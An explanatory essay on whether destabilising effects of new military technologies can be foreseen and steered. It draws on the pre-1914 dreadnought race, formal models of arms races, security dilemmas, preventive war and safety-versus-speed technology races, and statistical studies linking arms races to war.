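# Foreseeing and avoiding international instability caused by new technologies: whether it can be done, and when to act

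## What are these instabilities, and what would it mean to steer around one?

A new technology can unsettle relations between rival states by changing what each could do to the other in a war, or what each believes the other could do. The disturbance often passes, but sometimes it starts a vicious cycle, in which each side's response gives the other reason to respond again, leaving both worse off. The best-known form is the arms race, in which rivals build up weapons abnormally fast in response to each other. People have feared that battleships, bombers, nuclear missiles and, most recently, artificial intelligence would start such cycles.

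New technology can also increase stability. Surveillance satellites, for instance, give leaders more time to decide in a crisis, according to the *Introduction* to a *Texas National Security Review* roundtable on emerging technologies. The roundtable's contributors are still mostly pessimistic about the short to medium term. The naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War is a good case for learning the vocabulary, because the ships could be counted and historians have since studied both sides' records.

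### The Dreadnought race

By 1900 the British got 58 per cent of their calories from overseas, so a government that lost control of the sea could not feed the country. Since 1889 Britain had followed a "two-power standard", a policy of keeping a fleet larger than the next two combined (Churchill Archives Centre, *German naval threat*). Germany, which had the strongest army in Europe but no great naval tradition, passed laws in 1898 and 1900 to build a fleet about two-thirds the size of Britain's in capital ships, the largest class of warship. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who designed the programme, wanted the fleet as a deterrent and as a means of pressing Britain to accept Germany as an equal empire, according to Dirk Bönker's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (1914-1918-online, 2015).

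In a security dilemma, the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less secure. The naval race was only partly a security dilemma. Britain's fleet threatened German trade and ports, and Germany's threatened Britain's food supply, whatever either government intended. But Tirpitz wanted concessions as well as safety. Reassurance can calm a rivalry between two states that only want to be safe, but it does much less when one of them wants something the other will not give.

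In 1904 Britain had 39 battleships built or under construction and Germany had 24, according to Eric Dorn Brose's *Arms Race prior to 1914, Armament Policy* in 1914-1918-online. In February 1906 the Royal Navy launched HMS Dreadnought, and commissioned it that December. Dreadnought carried ten 12-inch guns, eight of which could fire to one side, while a typical battleship of the day carried four. Its steam turbines drove it at 21 knots, against 18 for the best of the older ships. Abbatiello (2016) writes in *Dreadnought, HMS* that the Royal Navy had at a stroke made all other battleships obsolete. Britain's lead of fifteen ships now counted for much less, because a rival that could never have closed that gap was only one ship behind in the new type.

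"Obsolete" is a little strong, because both navies kept older battleships in service until the war. The new ship also made Germany's earlier ships less valuable, as another 1914-1918-online entry notes. Still, governments and newspapers soon counted dreadnoughts and little else. Lawrence Sondhaus, a historian writing during the Cold War, compared them to nuclear warheads in this respect.

Each country's building programme then began to speed up the other's. Germany's Navy Bill of 1906 provided for three large ships a year, now of the new type. British planners were slow to react because until then they had worried more about France and Russia. In December 1907 the Admiralty, which ran the navy, proposed to start only two large ships in the coming year. Three months later the German parliament raised Germany's rate to four a year for four years. By the end of 1908 the Admiralty wanted to start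 at least six.

This led to the navy scare of 1909, when nobody in London could establish how fast Germany was building battleships. In the autumn of 1908 the British naval attaché in Berlin had reported that Germany was building an extra one. In fact, a shipbuilder, Schichau, had asked for an early contract to avoid laying off workers in Danzig. Ministers admitted to Parliament that they no longer knew the pace of German building, and an opponent read the admission back to them a year later, according to Hansard (1910), the official record of debates. They feared that Germany might have seventeen dreadnoughts in April 1912 instead of thirteen, The Spectator (1909) reported. Arthur Balfour, the leader of the opposition, predicted thirteen German dreadnoughts to ten British by December 1910, and between 21 and 25 German ones by July 1912, according to The Spectator of 20 March 1909. The German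 government had declared that it would not have thirteen before the end of 1912, and in August a member of Parliament asked the Foreign Secretary whether he still believed it, as Hansard (1909) records.

Britain responded by ordering four ships, then four more. When war broke out in August 1914, two years after the date in Balfour's forecast, Germany had 17 dreadnoughts and battlecruisers (a faster, more thinly armoured type) and Britain had 29, by Abbatiello's figures. Even Brose's higher count, which runs into 1915, gives Germany only 22. Those who raised the alarm were right that Germany was challenging Britain, but they greatly overestimated how fast it would build ships.

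Both governments could see what the race was costing, and they tried to negotiate. In 1909 Germany offered to build more slowly if Britain would first promise to stay neutral in a continental war. Britain wanted the slowdown first, and would not promise a neutrality that left Germany free to defeat France and Russia. In February 1912 the British war minister, Richard Haldane, went to Berlin to try again. Tirpitz offered to delay the first of several additional ships by a year. The talks failed over the same two demands. Bönker thinks they had no chance, because Tirpitz could block any bargain and neither government would accept a disadvantage. In May the German parliament voted for three extra dreadnoughts over five years and a larger army, according to Mental Floss' *World War I Centennial*.

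The Anglo-German naval race eased without a treaty, mainly because Germany had less money for ships. Germany was short of tax revenue and afraid of Russia. Its army spending rose from £46.9 million in 1911 to £78.3 million in 1913, and Brose finds that the shipbuilding budget fell by 15 per cent after 1911 as a result. Germany had also already lost the race. By Bönker's figures, which include ships under construction, Britain entered the war with 45 dreadnoughts and battlecruisers to Germany's 26.

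So competition at sea eased while competition on land intensified. In June 1914 Russia adopted a programme to enlarge its peacetime army by 45 per cent, to 1,885,000 men, by 1917. German generals faced a power shift, an expected change in how well each side would do in a war or in bargaining. A state that expects to lose from such a shift may consider preventive war, which means starting a war now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, said in early June that if war was to come, "the sooner, the better for us". After the war the former chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, conceded that it had in a way been a preventive war, because the soldiers had told him that Germany could still avoid defeat in 1914 but not two years later.

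Historians disagree about how much the naval race contributed to the war. Bönker holds that it did not cause the decision for war, though it damaged diplomacy and added to a panic among German elites about losing their place in the world. Brose argues that it played a direct part in turning a European war into a world war, because fear of German sea power helped to bring Britain in. They disagree less than they seem to, since Bönker is mainly explaining why the war began and Brose why it spread.

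Crisis stability is the condition in which neither side gains by striking first in a crisis. It concerns the next few days or hours, whereas preventive war concerns strength years ahead. Before 1914, people in both Britain and Germany dreaded a surprise attack on their warships at anchor. German leaders had in mind the British attack on Copenhagen in 1807, in which Denmark lost its fleet. If such an attack can succeed, waiting is dangerous for both sides, even one that would rather not fight. Writers on nuclear weapons often use the term more narrowly. In *New Technologies & Strategic Stability*, Chyba (2020) uses it to mean that even in a crisis states do not escalate to using nuclear weapons, whether on purpose or by mistake.

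The offence-defence balance is how easy attack is compared with defence, given the technology of the time. Sea mines gave even a weak navy like Turkey's a nearly impassable defence in narrow straits. Germany also planned to lure British ships over mines. Whether a weapon favours attack or defence therefore depends a good deal on where and why its owner uses it.

### Four things "steering" can mean

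Steering around an instability could mean preventing a technology, delaying it, changing its form or deployment, or changing the relations between the states that hold it. Success at one of these is poor evidence that another would work.

Prevention means keeping a technology out of use altogether. Critics then and since have blamed Admiral John Fisher, the professional head of the Royal Navy, for giving up Britain's advantage by building Dreadnought. His defenders reply that another navy was about to build a similar ship. An Italian engineer, Vittorio Cuniberti, had publicised the idea of an "all big gun" battleship in 1903, and the Admiralty had learned that the American, Italian and Japanese navies were planning such ships. Britain could not have prevented them without an agreement among several navies, and no such agreement was available.

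Delay is a more modest aim. The United States began its first two ships of the type in December 1906 and finished them in early 1910, so if Britain had waited, it might have kept the full value of its old fleet for about three years longer. That is a guess, since other navies might have hurried. The value of delay also depends on what someone does with the time. Tirpitz's 1912 offer would have postponed a ship by a year, and Britain would still have had to match it.

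Changing form or deployment means accepting the technology but altering how states build it or where they put it. Chyba gives the Cold War example of a missile that carries several warheads, each aimed at a separate target. If the missile is in a fixed silo, an enemy has an incentive to attack it, because the enemy can hope to destroy many warheads by using one or two. Putting the same missile on a submarine that the enemy cannot find removes that incentive, though a large number of them may still make the other side fear an overwhelming first strike.

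The last kind of steering settles the political dispute and leaves the weapons in place. In 1900 Britain kept its best battleships at Gibraltar and Malta in case of war with France. In 1904 the two countries settled their differences over North Africa. France kept its navy, but within a decade the two naval staffs were dividing the defence of the Channel and the Mediterranean between them. The agreement did far more to end a naval rivalry than anything Haldane took to Berlin. But better relations between two states can look like encirclement to a third. German leaders had counted on Britain and France remaining enemies, and they responded to the agreement by provoking a crisis over Morocco in 1905, which drove the British and French closer together.

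### Three questions, and what would answer them

To judge whether anyone can see such an instability in time, we would need predictions that people wrote down beforehand, with dates and preferably numbers, including the alarms that came to nothing as well as the famous hits. We should also separate foreseeing a machine from foreseeing its political effects. Cuniberti described the ship three years early, but that doesn't count as foreseeing the race. Even a correct prediction can come too late to help anyone, as Edward Grey's did. In early 1914 Grey, the Foreign Secretary, said that excessive spending on armaments must lead to a catastrophe, but saw "very little to be done" about it, as Brose relates.

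Judging whether early action helps or harms requires an estimate of what would have happened without it. Researchers can compare similar rivalries with and without early action, or search archives for signs that a government changed course because of a treaty or a warning rather than for its own reasons. The German naval cuts after 1911 show why this estimate is needed. If Haldane had come home with an agreement, people would probably have credited it with cuts that the army was about to force anyway.

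This is harder still when people heed a warning and the danger never arrives, because the warning may have worked or it may have been mistaken. Sometimes the details show which. Balfour's forecast for 1912 included a number of German ships, which British building could do little to change. By the ministers' own reckoning a German dreadnought took about two and a half years to build, so any ship ready in July 1912 had to be under way by about the beginning of 1910. Germany kept to the four a year in its 1908 law and never started the extra ships Balfour predicted. His defenders could still say that Britain escaped inferiority in 1912 because it built the eight ships, but his number for German ships was wrong, and acting on it sped up the race. Few warnings can be checked this clearly, because most are about wars rather than things one can count.

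Deciding when to stop studying and act requires estimates of how much more study would teach, how fast the chances to act are disappearing, and whether moving too soon or too late would do more harm. Convergence Analysis, a research group concerned with humanity's long-term future, includes several of these among its open questions, such as when windows of opportunity open and close and what harm well-meant work on a risk might do. The timing is hard because a technology is easiest to change before anyone knows what it will do, a problem called the Collingridge dilemma. When Fisher's designers began work in late 1904, a handful of people could have altered the ship or dropped it, but none of them could have known what would follow. The consequences were clear by 1912, but by then, Bönker finds, shipyards, political parties, newspapers and mass navy leagues in both countries had a stake in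 carrying on.

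## How can a new technology push rival states into a cycle or a war?

Fisher's designers could not have predicted how their ship would affect relations between Britain and Germany without a theory of how a weapon affects the decisions of two governments. Scholars have since produced several. In the simplest, each state reacts to the other's arms. In others, a state cannot protect itself without threatening its neighbours, fights early because it expects to be weaker later, or neglects safety in order to be first. These processes can occur at the same time, and a forecaster would have to measure different things for each.

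### Action and reaction

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist and pacifist, described an arms race with two equations. Let x and y be the two states' levels of armament, and t be time:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The term dx/dt is the rate at which the first state's arms are growing. The state arms faster the more arms its rival has (ky), and more slowly the more arms it is already paying for (ax). The constant g stands for grievance or ambition, which would make the state arm even if its rival had no arms. The second state behaves the same way, with its own constants l, b and h.

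Suppose a and b measure how strongly the burden of paying for arms restrains each of two rival states, and k and l measure how strongly each responds to the other's arms. If ab is greater than kl, the burden outweighs the urge to respond, and both states' arms settle at a fixed level. If kl is greater and both states have grievances, their arms grow without limit.

If two identical states have a = b = 1 and g = h = 1, setting growth to zero gives each an armament level of 1/(1 − k). With a reactivity (k and l) of 0.5, each side settles at 2, and with 0.9 each settles at 10. With 1.1 the formula gives −10, which is impossible, and both sides instead keep building arms forever.

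So a small error near the threshold ruins a forecast. An analyst who estimates reactivity at 0.95, give or take 0.1, cannot say whether arms will level off at about 7 or never level off. Watching the early stages doesn't help much. If t is in years and both sides start with no arms, then after one year arms have reached 0.95 in a race with reactivity 0.9 and 1.05 in a race with reactivity 1.1. Ordinary errors in counting a rival's weapons could hide a gap of that size. After ten years the figures are 6.3 and 17.2, so the races are easy to tell apart, but by then both countries have built the weapons, which is the problem the Collingridge dilemma describes.

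A new technology can change several terms in the equations. It might make each enemy weapon more alarming, which raises k, or make arms cheaper, which lowers a. HMS Dreadnought mainly changed the starting levels, by removing most of Britain's lead in battleships. In the stable case the starting levels don't affect where a race ends, so under these equations the ship alone would have caused only a temporary rush of building. To change the outcome, it would also have had to change how strongly governments reacted to each other's ships or how much they were willing to pay.

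Forecasting with this model requires estimating six constants, usually from a few years of budgets, and assuming that they won't change. Germany's changed after 1911, when the army took the money and left the country less able to pay for ships. In Richardson's model, states also respond to what the rival really has and never think ahead. In 1909 British ministers were responding to German ships that nobody had started building, so for Britain the y in the equation would have to be what ministers believed about German ships.

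### The security dilemma

Richardson took the strength of each side's reaction as given. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) helped explain why states react strongly in some periods and weakly in others. In Jervis's account, the strongest driver of the security dilemma is a state's fear that it will hold back while its rival does not. In the American debate over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, opponents thought the country had enough of a safety margin to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought such a lead would make catastrophe all but certain. If its margin is too narrow, a state has to act on the first ambiguous sign instead of waiting to see what its rival does.

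Jervis argued that two things largely decide how severe the security dilemma is. One is the offence-defence balance. Its economic side is how much a state must spend to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack. If that is less than a dollar, each response is smaller than the build-up that provoked it, and the competition dies down. In Richardson's terms, reactivity is below the threshold. The balance's operational side, which governs crisis stability, is whether a state with the forces it already has does better by attacking or by waiting.

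The other thing is whether governments can tell offensive arms from defensive ones. Fortresses cannot cross a border, so a state that buys only fortresses shows its neighbours that it is not planning an invasion. Where arms differ in this way, peaceful states can recognise each other, and they get some warning when an aggressor starts to buy the other kind. They can also agree to ban the weapons that are most useful for attack. Combining the two gives Jervis's four cases:

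| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive and defensive arms look the same | The most dangerous case. Peaceful states buy the same arms as aggressors, and striking first is often the best protection. | A security dilemma exists, but peaceful states can often all be safe enough. |
| Offensive and defensive arms look different | Peaceful states need not threaten each other, but aggression can succeed. Rivals get some warning. | The safest case. Aggressors reveal themselves and have little hope of winning. |

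Nuclear missiles can fall into any of the four cases, depending on where states put them and what else they own. Chyba's multiple-warhead missiles in fixed silos belong in the most dangerous case if both sides rely on them. If both rely on hidden submarines, neither side's missiles threaten the other's, so each can build as many as it likes without the other having to respond, at least while neither believes in fighting a limited nuclear war. An effective way of hunting submarines would move the two states from the safest case to the one in which aggression can succeed, even if neither built a new missile, so a forecaster who watched only the missiles would miss the change.

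What leaders think a new technology can do matters as much as what it can actually do, so placing it in the table requires knowing both. Jervis says that Europe before 1914 came close to the most dangerous case because generals and ministers thought that attack had a great advantage. They had drawn this lesson from the short, decisive wars of the previous century. States adjusted their defence budgets sharply in response to one another, and Jervis is not surprised that Richardson's theory fits the period well. But machine guns and trenches in fact gave the defender an overwhelming advantage. Jervis argues that if leaders had understood their weapons, Europe would have been in the safest case.

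Even with a recent war to study, experts find it hard to judge whether a technology favours attack or defence. After the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, early analyses concluded that cheap anti-tank and anti-aircraft missiles had restored the defender's advantage. Later analyses cast doubt on this, and by 1978 Jervis could offer no firm judgement. Telling offensive weapons from defensive ones is no easier. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft missiles, although they look purely defensive because they can be used only when enemy aircraft come to them. Delegates to the disarmament conferences between the world wars spent much of their time trying to make this distinction. One of the few things most of them agreed on was that heavy tanks and mobile heavy guns were especially useful to a state planning an attack.

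Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, questions how safe states are even in the safest case, when defence has the advantage. Every state then has reason to buy defensive arms, including a greedy one that is biding its time, so buying them proves little about a state's motives. A peaceful state has to make large concessions before others believe it. In Montgomery's view, states can show their motives safely only when arms are distinguishable and neither attack nor defence has the edge. Two states might therefore live behind strong defences for decades without learning whether to trust each other, and then find that an invention has made those defences useless.

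An advantage for attack also does not necessarily make war more likely. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) separates three meanings of such an advantage. It may mean that a state is more likely to win if it strikes first, that attacking costs less than defending, or that battles end in total victory or defeat more often than in stalemate. The third can make war less likely, because a government that cares most about survival will not want to risk it. *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (2024) likewise has a formal model in which a greater advantage for attack sometimes produces better outcomes.

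An advantage to attacking first can leave two states with no stable peace. Suppose the winner of a war takes a disputed territory, and war costs each state the equivalent of a tenth of it. State A would win with probability 0.7 if it attacked first, and 0.4 if State B did. A can therefore expect 0.6 of the territory from attacking, and B can expect 0.5 (a 0.6 chance of winning, less 0.1). Neither will accept less in peacetime than it expects from attacking. Their demands add up to 1.1 territories, so no division can satisfy both. If war cost each state 0.2 instead, the demands would add up to 0.9, leaving a little room for a deal.

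Fearon doubts that real states often face a first-strike advantage so large that no peaceful agreement is possible. European leaders in 1914 overestimated the benefits of striking first, but they had lived at peace with the same weapons and beliefs. More plausibly, an advantage in striking first narrows the range of possible agreements, which makes quarrels with other causes harder to settle.

### Power shifts and preventive war

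The historian A. J. P. Taylor argued that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war. War destroys things both sides want, so there should be terms that would leave each better off than fighting. Fearon argues that rivals can fail to agree on such terms, even when both can see which state is rising, because of a commitment problem: the rising state cannot bind itself to keep today's terms once it is strong enough to demand better ones.

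Suppose two states are dividing a prize worth 1 a year, such as the revenue of a province. Each values next year's income at 0.9 of this year's (the discount factor), so owning the whole prize forever is worth 10 today. The winner of a war would keep the prize for good, and war would cost each side 0.5. The declining state would win a war now with probability 0.6, so fighting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.5 = 5.5 to it.

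The rising state would like to keep the peace until it has grown stronger. The most it can offer the declining state this year is the whole prize, worth 1. From next year on, it can dictate terms and will leave the declining state only just enough to keep it from fighting. If p is the declining state's later chance of winning a war, that amount is 10p − 0.5, which counts for 0.9 as much today because it is a year away. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.9(10p − 0.5) to the declining state. When p is 0.55, this equals 5.5, the value of fighting now. If p will be any lower, the declining state does better by fighting at once, so a drop of slightly more than five percentage points in its chance of winning is enough to start a war.

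War leaves both states worse off than a peaceful split would. An arbitrator could give the declining state 60 per cent of the prize every year and its rival 40 per cent. This would be worth 6 to the declining state and 4 to the rival, compared with 5.5 and 3.5 from war. The rival would gladly promise this split, but nobody could make it keep that promise later.

The threshold of 0.55 depends on who sets the terms. In Fearon's model, the rising state makes every demand. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, instead considers the most that a rising state could credibly promise, which is everything except what it could later get by fighting. In the example, this makes peace worth up to 1 + 0.9(10p + 0.5), and war becomes unavoidable only if p will fall below 0.45. If both sides expect p to fall to 0.5, there is a war under Fearon's bargaining rule, but a peaceful settlement is still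 possible under Powell's. Powell's general condition is that bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is what the two sides would save by not fighting.

Making war more destructive does not necessarily make it easier to avoid. If each side in the example lost 1 by fighting instead of 0.5, Fearon's threshold would hardly move, from 0.55 to 0.54. The declining state would find war less attractive now, but its rival could also demand larger concessions later. Powell's threshold would drop from 0.45 to 0.34. A more destructive weapon makes preventive war much easier to avoid only if the rising state can share some of what both gain by keeping the peace.

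A sudden shift in power is more likely to cause war than a gradual one. On Fearon's terms, a fall in the declining state's chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.5 in a single year brings war. A fall to 0.56, then 0.52, then 0.5 does not, because each year's prize is big enough to make up for that year's loss of power. This is a good reason to slow a technology down even when nobody can stop it. A forecaster would need to know each side's chance of winning now and in a few years, how quickly that will change, and what the rising state can offer meanwhile. In 1914 German generals thought they had about two years before a war became too dangerous. But no general staff could have measured its chances to within five percentage points, and in the example an error of that size is enough to turn peace into war.

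So far in this section, both sides have known what was coming. But weapons programmes are usually secret, and a government normally chooses whether to start one. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argued in *Known Unknowns* (2014) that if a rival could see the programme, starting it would invite an attack, so a sensible government would often not start. If the rival cannot see it, the government may be tempted to build in secret, and the rival may attack because it suspects a programme.

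Even a weak suspicion can be enough to prompt an attack. Suppose the declining state would have a 0.6 chance of winning a later war if its rival had no new weapon, and a 0.4 chance if the rival had finished one. Its average chance of winning later falls below 0.55 once it thinks the weapon is more than 25 per cent likely. If it attacked at that point, the rival would have no such weapon on the way nearly three times out of four. Debs and Monteiro's main illustration is the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which the United States and its allies launched largely over weapons programmes that Iraq had already given up.

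The risk of war also depends on how far a weapons programme has progressed. In a model by Bas and Coe (2016), a strong state receives unreliable reports about a rival's progress towards a new weapon. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) write in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that the estimated time to completion predicts preventive war better than the existence of a programme does. A state may therefore tolerate a rival's programme for years and become likely to attack only when its intelligence service reports that the weapon is nearly finished.

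Rival states often can't settle a disagreement about their relative strength by showing each other what they have. Fearon's account of the Russo-Japanese War of 1904 shows why. Japanese leaders knew much better than the Russians how good the Japanese army was, and a more realistic Russian government might have made concessions. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japan's claims about its army, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning harder. The same problem arises with any technology that works best as a surprise.

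Better knowledge does not always make peace more likely. Powell notes that Britain became more willing to fight in 1939 as it grew surer of what Hitler wanted. Its earlier uncertainty had been a reason to keep making concessions.

### Trading safety for speed

A race can also end in disaster without a war if the technology is dangerous and the competitors don't take the time to make it safe. During the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, the physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear reaction might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations showed this was very unlikely, but Teller and others kept worrying until the first test in 1945. They pressed ahead partly because they did not know how far Germany had got. Albert Einstein, who had urged the American government to look into the bomb, later said he would have done nothing for it if he had known Germany would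 fail.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple model of this trade-off. They had artificial intelligence in mind, but the model fits any technology that greatly rewards whoever builds it first. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the technology. The winner's safety level is also its chance of success. If it fails, the result is a disaster, worth 0 to every team. If it succeeds, the outcome is worth 1 to the winner and 1 minus "enmity" to each loser, so at an enmity of 1 each team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

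Take two teams with an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2, and vary only what they know.

If neither team knows even its own capability, both choose complete safety and the risk of disaster is zero. Giving up one point of safety would raise a team's chance of winning by half a point, but the team would lose just as much through accidents in the half of cases where it would have won anyway.

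If each team knows its own capability but not its rival's, each sets its safety at half its capability, so weaker teams take more risk. But a weak team wins only when its rival is even weaker, which keeps the risk of disaster down to one in three.

If both teams know everything, the weaker one drops all precautions, since it has nothing to lose. The leader can then be only as careful as its lead allows. A lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of at most 0.3, which means a 70 per cent chance of disaster. In three out of four races, the lead is too small for complete safety, and the overall risk of disaster rises to about 42 per cent.

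Knowing a rival's progress can make a race more dangerous, but the result depends on the numbers chosen. With half the enmity and half the maximum capability, the risk is about 56 per cent when teams know only their own strength, but 42 per cent when they know each other's. Armstrong and colleagues recognised this reversal and advised openness or secrecy depending on the kind of race.

Their model also leaves out luck, because the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues added it through what they call decisiveness, or how much a small lead improves the chance of winning. A lead of half a point gives a 62 per cent chance of victory at a decisiveness of 1, and a 95 per cent chance at 6. Less decisive races are usually safer, because teams gain less by cutting corners. Openness also helps in these races. Rivals who can see each other's progress may find that they are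 far apart and compete less, or that they are close and compete recklessly. Emery-Xu and colleagues show that the second effect outweighs the first only when decisiveness is high. In the example they plot, which has an enmity of 0.9, the change comes at a decisiveness of about 6.

Inspections that reassured a declining state could remove its reason for preventive war. But in a close race for a decisive technology, the same inspections would show both sides how close they were, which could make the race more dangerous. This complicates the usual case for openness.

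The historical evidence for these models is thin. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate theirs with four cases, one for each combination of a large or small gap and public or private information. In one case, the missile race of the late 1950s, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds by 1959. The United States built quickly because it thought it was behind. In 1961 it learned that it had 40 long-range missiles to the Soviet Union's four. By 1965 it had more than 1,000. It built most of these after learning it was ahead, so its earlier ignorance can explain why the race began but not why it continued.

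Decisiveness is also hard to measure, so Emery-Xu and colleagues use scientists' confidence as a rough guide. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the range had narrowed, and the United States was working secretly and very quickly to build a bomb. The model predicts this, but the United States had also entered the war in December 1941, which would have made it hurry anyway.

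A government can also wait until it understands a technology better before using it. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe include this choice in their model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, and find that the competitor in second place is sometimes the most dangerous. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is far behind, the laggard does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and the laggard is fairly capable, it takes the risk of cutting corners to try to get ahead, and everyone is safer once it has caught up. A forecaster would therefore need to know how much each side fears losing, as well as who is ahead.

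Making a technology safer can increase the danger. Suppose a design would cause a disaster in 40 per cent of uses, so neither side uses it. If engineers reduce the figure to 15 per cent, both governments may decide that the design is worth the risk, and the chance of a disaster from it would then rise from zero to 15 per cent or more. This happens only if the rivals had been holding back. If they were already using the riskiest version, the improvement simply makes a disaster less likely. Judging in advance whether a safety improvement will help therefore requires finding out which versions the rivals are already prepared to use.

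## Does the technology cause the cycle, or do politics and beliefs?

The formal models predict what governments will do from properties of a technology, such as how much it favours attack. They help a forecaster only if those properties drive events. If territorial quarrels or mistaken beliefs matter more, an engineer who understood a new weapon perfectly could still misjudge its political effects.

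### Do arms races lead to war?

*Arms Races and Escalation* (Wallace, 1979) tried to answer part of this question by examining which of 99 serious disputes between major powers became wars. For each dispute, Wallace fitted a curve to each side's military spending, estimated how fast each was growing, and multiplied the two rates. A high score was supposed to mean that both sides were arming quickly at the same time. Of the 28 disputes with an arms race, 23 (82 per cent) ended in war, compared with three of the other 71 (4 per cent).

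Critics, including Weede (1980) and Diehl (1983), soon attacked these numbers in articles that reused Wallace's title. Diehl could not reproduce Wallace's scores. One problem is that Wallace multiplied the two sides' growth rates. Growth of 8 per cent on both sides gives a score of 64, but so does growth of 32 per cent on one side and 2 per cent on the other, even though the second case is hardly an arms race. A bigger problem is that Wallace counted each pair of enemies as a separate case, so the two world wars supplied most of his evidence. He even included the Soviet Union and Japan in 1945, when the Second World War was nearly over.

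Diehl recoded the disputes and ended up with 86, from 1816 to 1970. A quarter of those that followed a mutual build-up became wars, compared with about one in eight of the rest. Nearly 77 per cent of the wars had no such build-up before them. He saw no real relationship between build-ups and war, but his sample was too small to show much. Only about a dozen of the disputes followed a build-up, and three of those became wars, when about two would have been expected if build-ups made no difference.

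In *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997), Sample tried several measures of an arms race on several lists of disputes. She found a positive link between arms races and escalation to war every time, even when she left out the contested pairs of countries from the world wars. In one test, 14 of 53 disputes with an arms race became wars (26 per cent), compared with 17 of 204 without one (8 per cent). If the disputes were independent of each other, a gap that large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times.

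It is useful to know that the risk was three times as high, but an arms race is still a poor predictor of war. Someone who predicted war in every one of those disputes with an arms race would have been wrong 39 times out of 53 and would have missed 17 of the 31 wars. Decades earlier, Richardson had similarly found that historians mentioned an arms race for only 10 of the 84 wars between 1820 and 1929.

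All of these statistical studies begin with disputes, which creates a selection problem. Governments often say that they arm to deter, and the data cannot include disputes that deterrence prevented. Suppose 100 pairs of rivals are in arms races and 100 are not. The racing pairs have 10 disputes, of which 3 become wars. The others have 40 disputes, of which 4 become wars. A study of disputes would report a 30 per cent risk of war with an arms race and a 10 per cent risk without one, even though the racing pairs fought fewer wars.

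Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, dealt with this by identifying arms races separately from disputes. They studied "strategic rivals", pairs of states that saw each other as competitors and threats, from 1816 to 1993. Arms races were associated with more disputes and more wars, the opposite of what deterrence would predict. In a provisional count of confrontations between such rivals, 20 of the 95 that followed a mutual build-up became wars (21 per cent), compared with 180 of the other 2,229 (8 per cent). These rates are close to Sample's. The economists Benmelech and Monteiro find slightly more support for deterrence, but they too conclude that even sharp rises in military spending have only a modest deterrent effect.

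None of this shows that the arms caused the wars, because states don't enter arms races at random. *Uncertainty, Salient Stakes, and the Causes of Conventional Arms Races* (Rider 2013) looks for the origins of races in uncertainty and in what the rivals are disputing. A valuable piece of territory could produce both the race and the war. Governments also buy weapons because they expect to fight. Eritrea and Ethiopia arguably began building up in 1996 and went to war in 1998, and the build-up may have been a symptom of the coming war. Gibler and colleagues tried to account for existing hostility by modelling the start of a dispute separately from its escalation, and they still found the link. But a model can't fully adjust for hostility that nobody has measured. *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate* (Crescenzi and Diehl 1998) called for tests of whether the link was direct, indirect or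 spurious, and researchers still disagree.

A better test would need something, perhaps a surprising invention, that pushed some rivals into a race for reasons unrelated to their quarrel. These studies measure spending or mutual build-ups, not inventions, so they cannot distinguish a race that began with a new ship from one that began with a border dispute. Spending data can't even prove that two states were reacting to each other, so Nioutsikos proposes using it only to find periods of mutual build-up, and then studying each period's history for the motives.

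The difference between money and inventions may matter a good deal. Huntington, in *Arms Races* (1958), thought that races in quality, where rivals keep replacing their weapons with better ones, were less dangerous than races in numbers. He suggested that a race in quality might be preferable to fighting limited wars as a way for the United States and the Soviet Union to compete. The two kinds of race are hard to separate, though, since a race in numbers followed Dreadnought's leap in quality.

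### Easy attack, or belief in it

Offence-defence theory links technology to war more directly, claiming that war becomes more likely when weapons make attack easy. In 1984 the political scientist Stephen Van Evera shifted the emphasis from weapons to leaders' beliefs about them. Like Jervis, he thought that the weapons of 1914 favoured defence and that Europe's leaders believed the opposite. He called this belief the "cult of the offensive" and treated it as a principal cause of the First World War.

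In Van Evera's account, the belief that attackers would win made conquest look feasible, so governments wanted more territory and feared their neighbours more. It made mobilising a day or two before the enemy look decisive, so generals wanted orders while diplomats were still talking. It also made Russia's growing army look more alarming to Germans who expected an attacker to win.

If he is right, a forecaster in 1910 would have learned more from the generals' war plans than from studying their machine guns.

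Keir Lieber doubts that even beliefs about attack and defence mattered much. In *Grasping the Technological Peace* (2000), he examined railways, better artillery and small arms, tanks, and nuclear weapons. Theorists usually expect inventions that improve mobility to help attackers and those that improve firepower to help defenders. Lieber challenged the idea that inventions can be sorted this way.

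Railways are hard to classify as offensive or defensive because they helped attackers reach the border but helped defenders once the attackers had crossed it. Prussia used them to gather its armies quickly against Austria in 1866 and France in 1870. In 1914, the German armies marched beyond their own railheads, while the French moved troops by rail to stop them short of Paris.

Lieber argues more broadly in *War and the Engineers: The Primacy of Politics over Technology* (2008) that leaders go to war because of what they want and how much power they expect to have, and rarely because an invention has made attack look easy.

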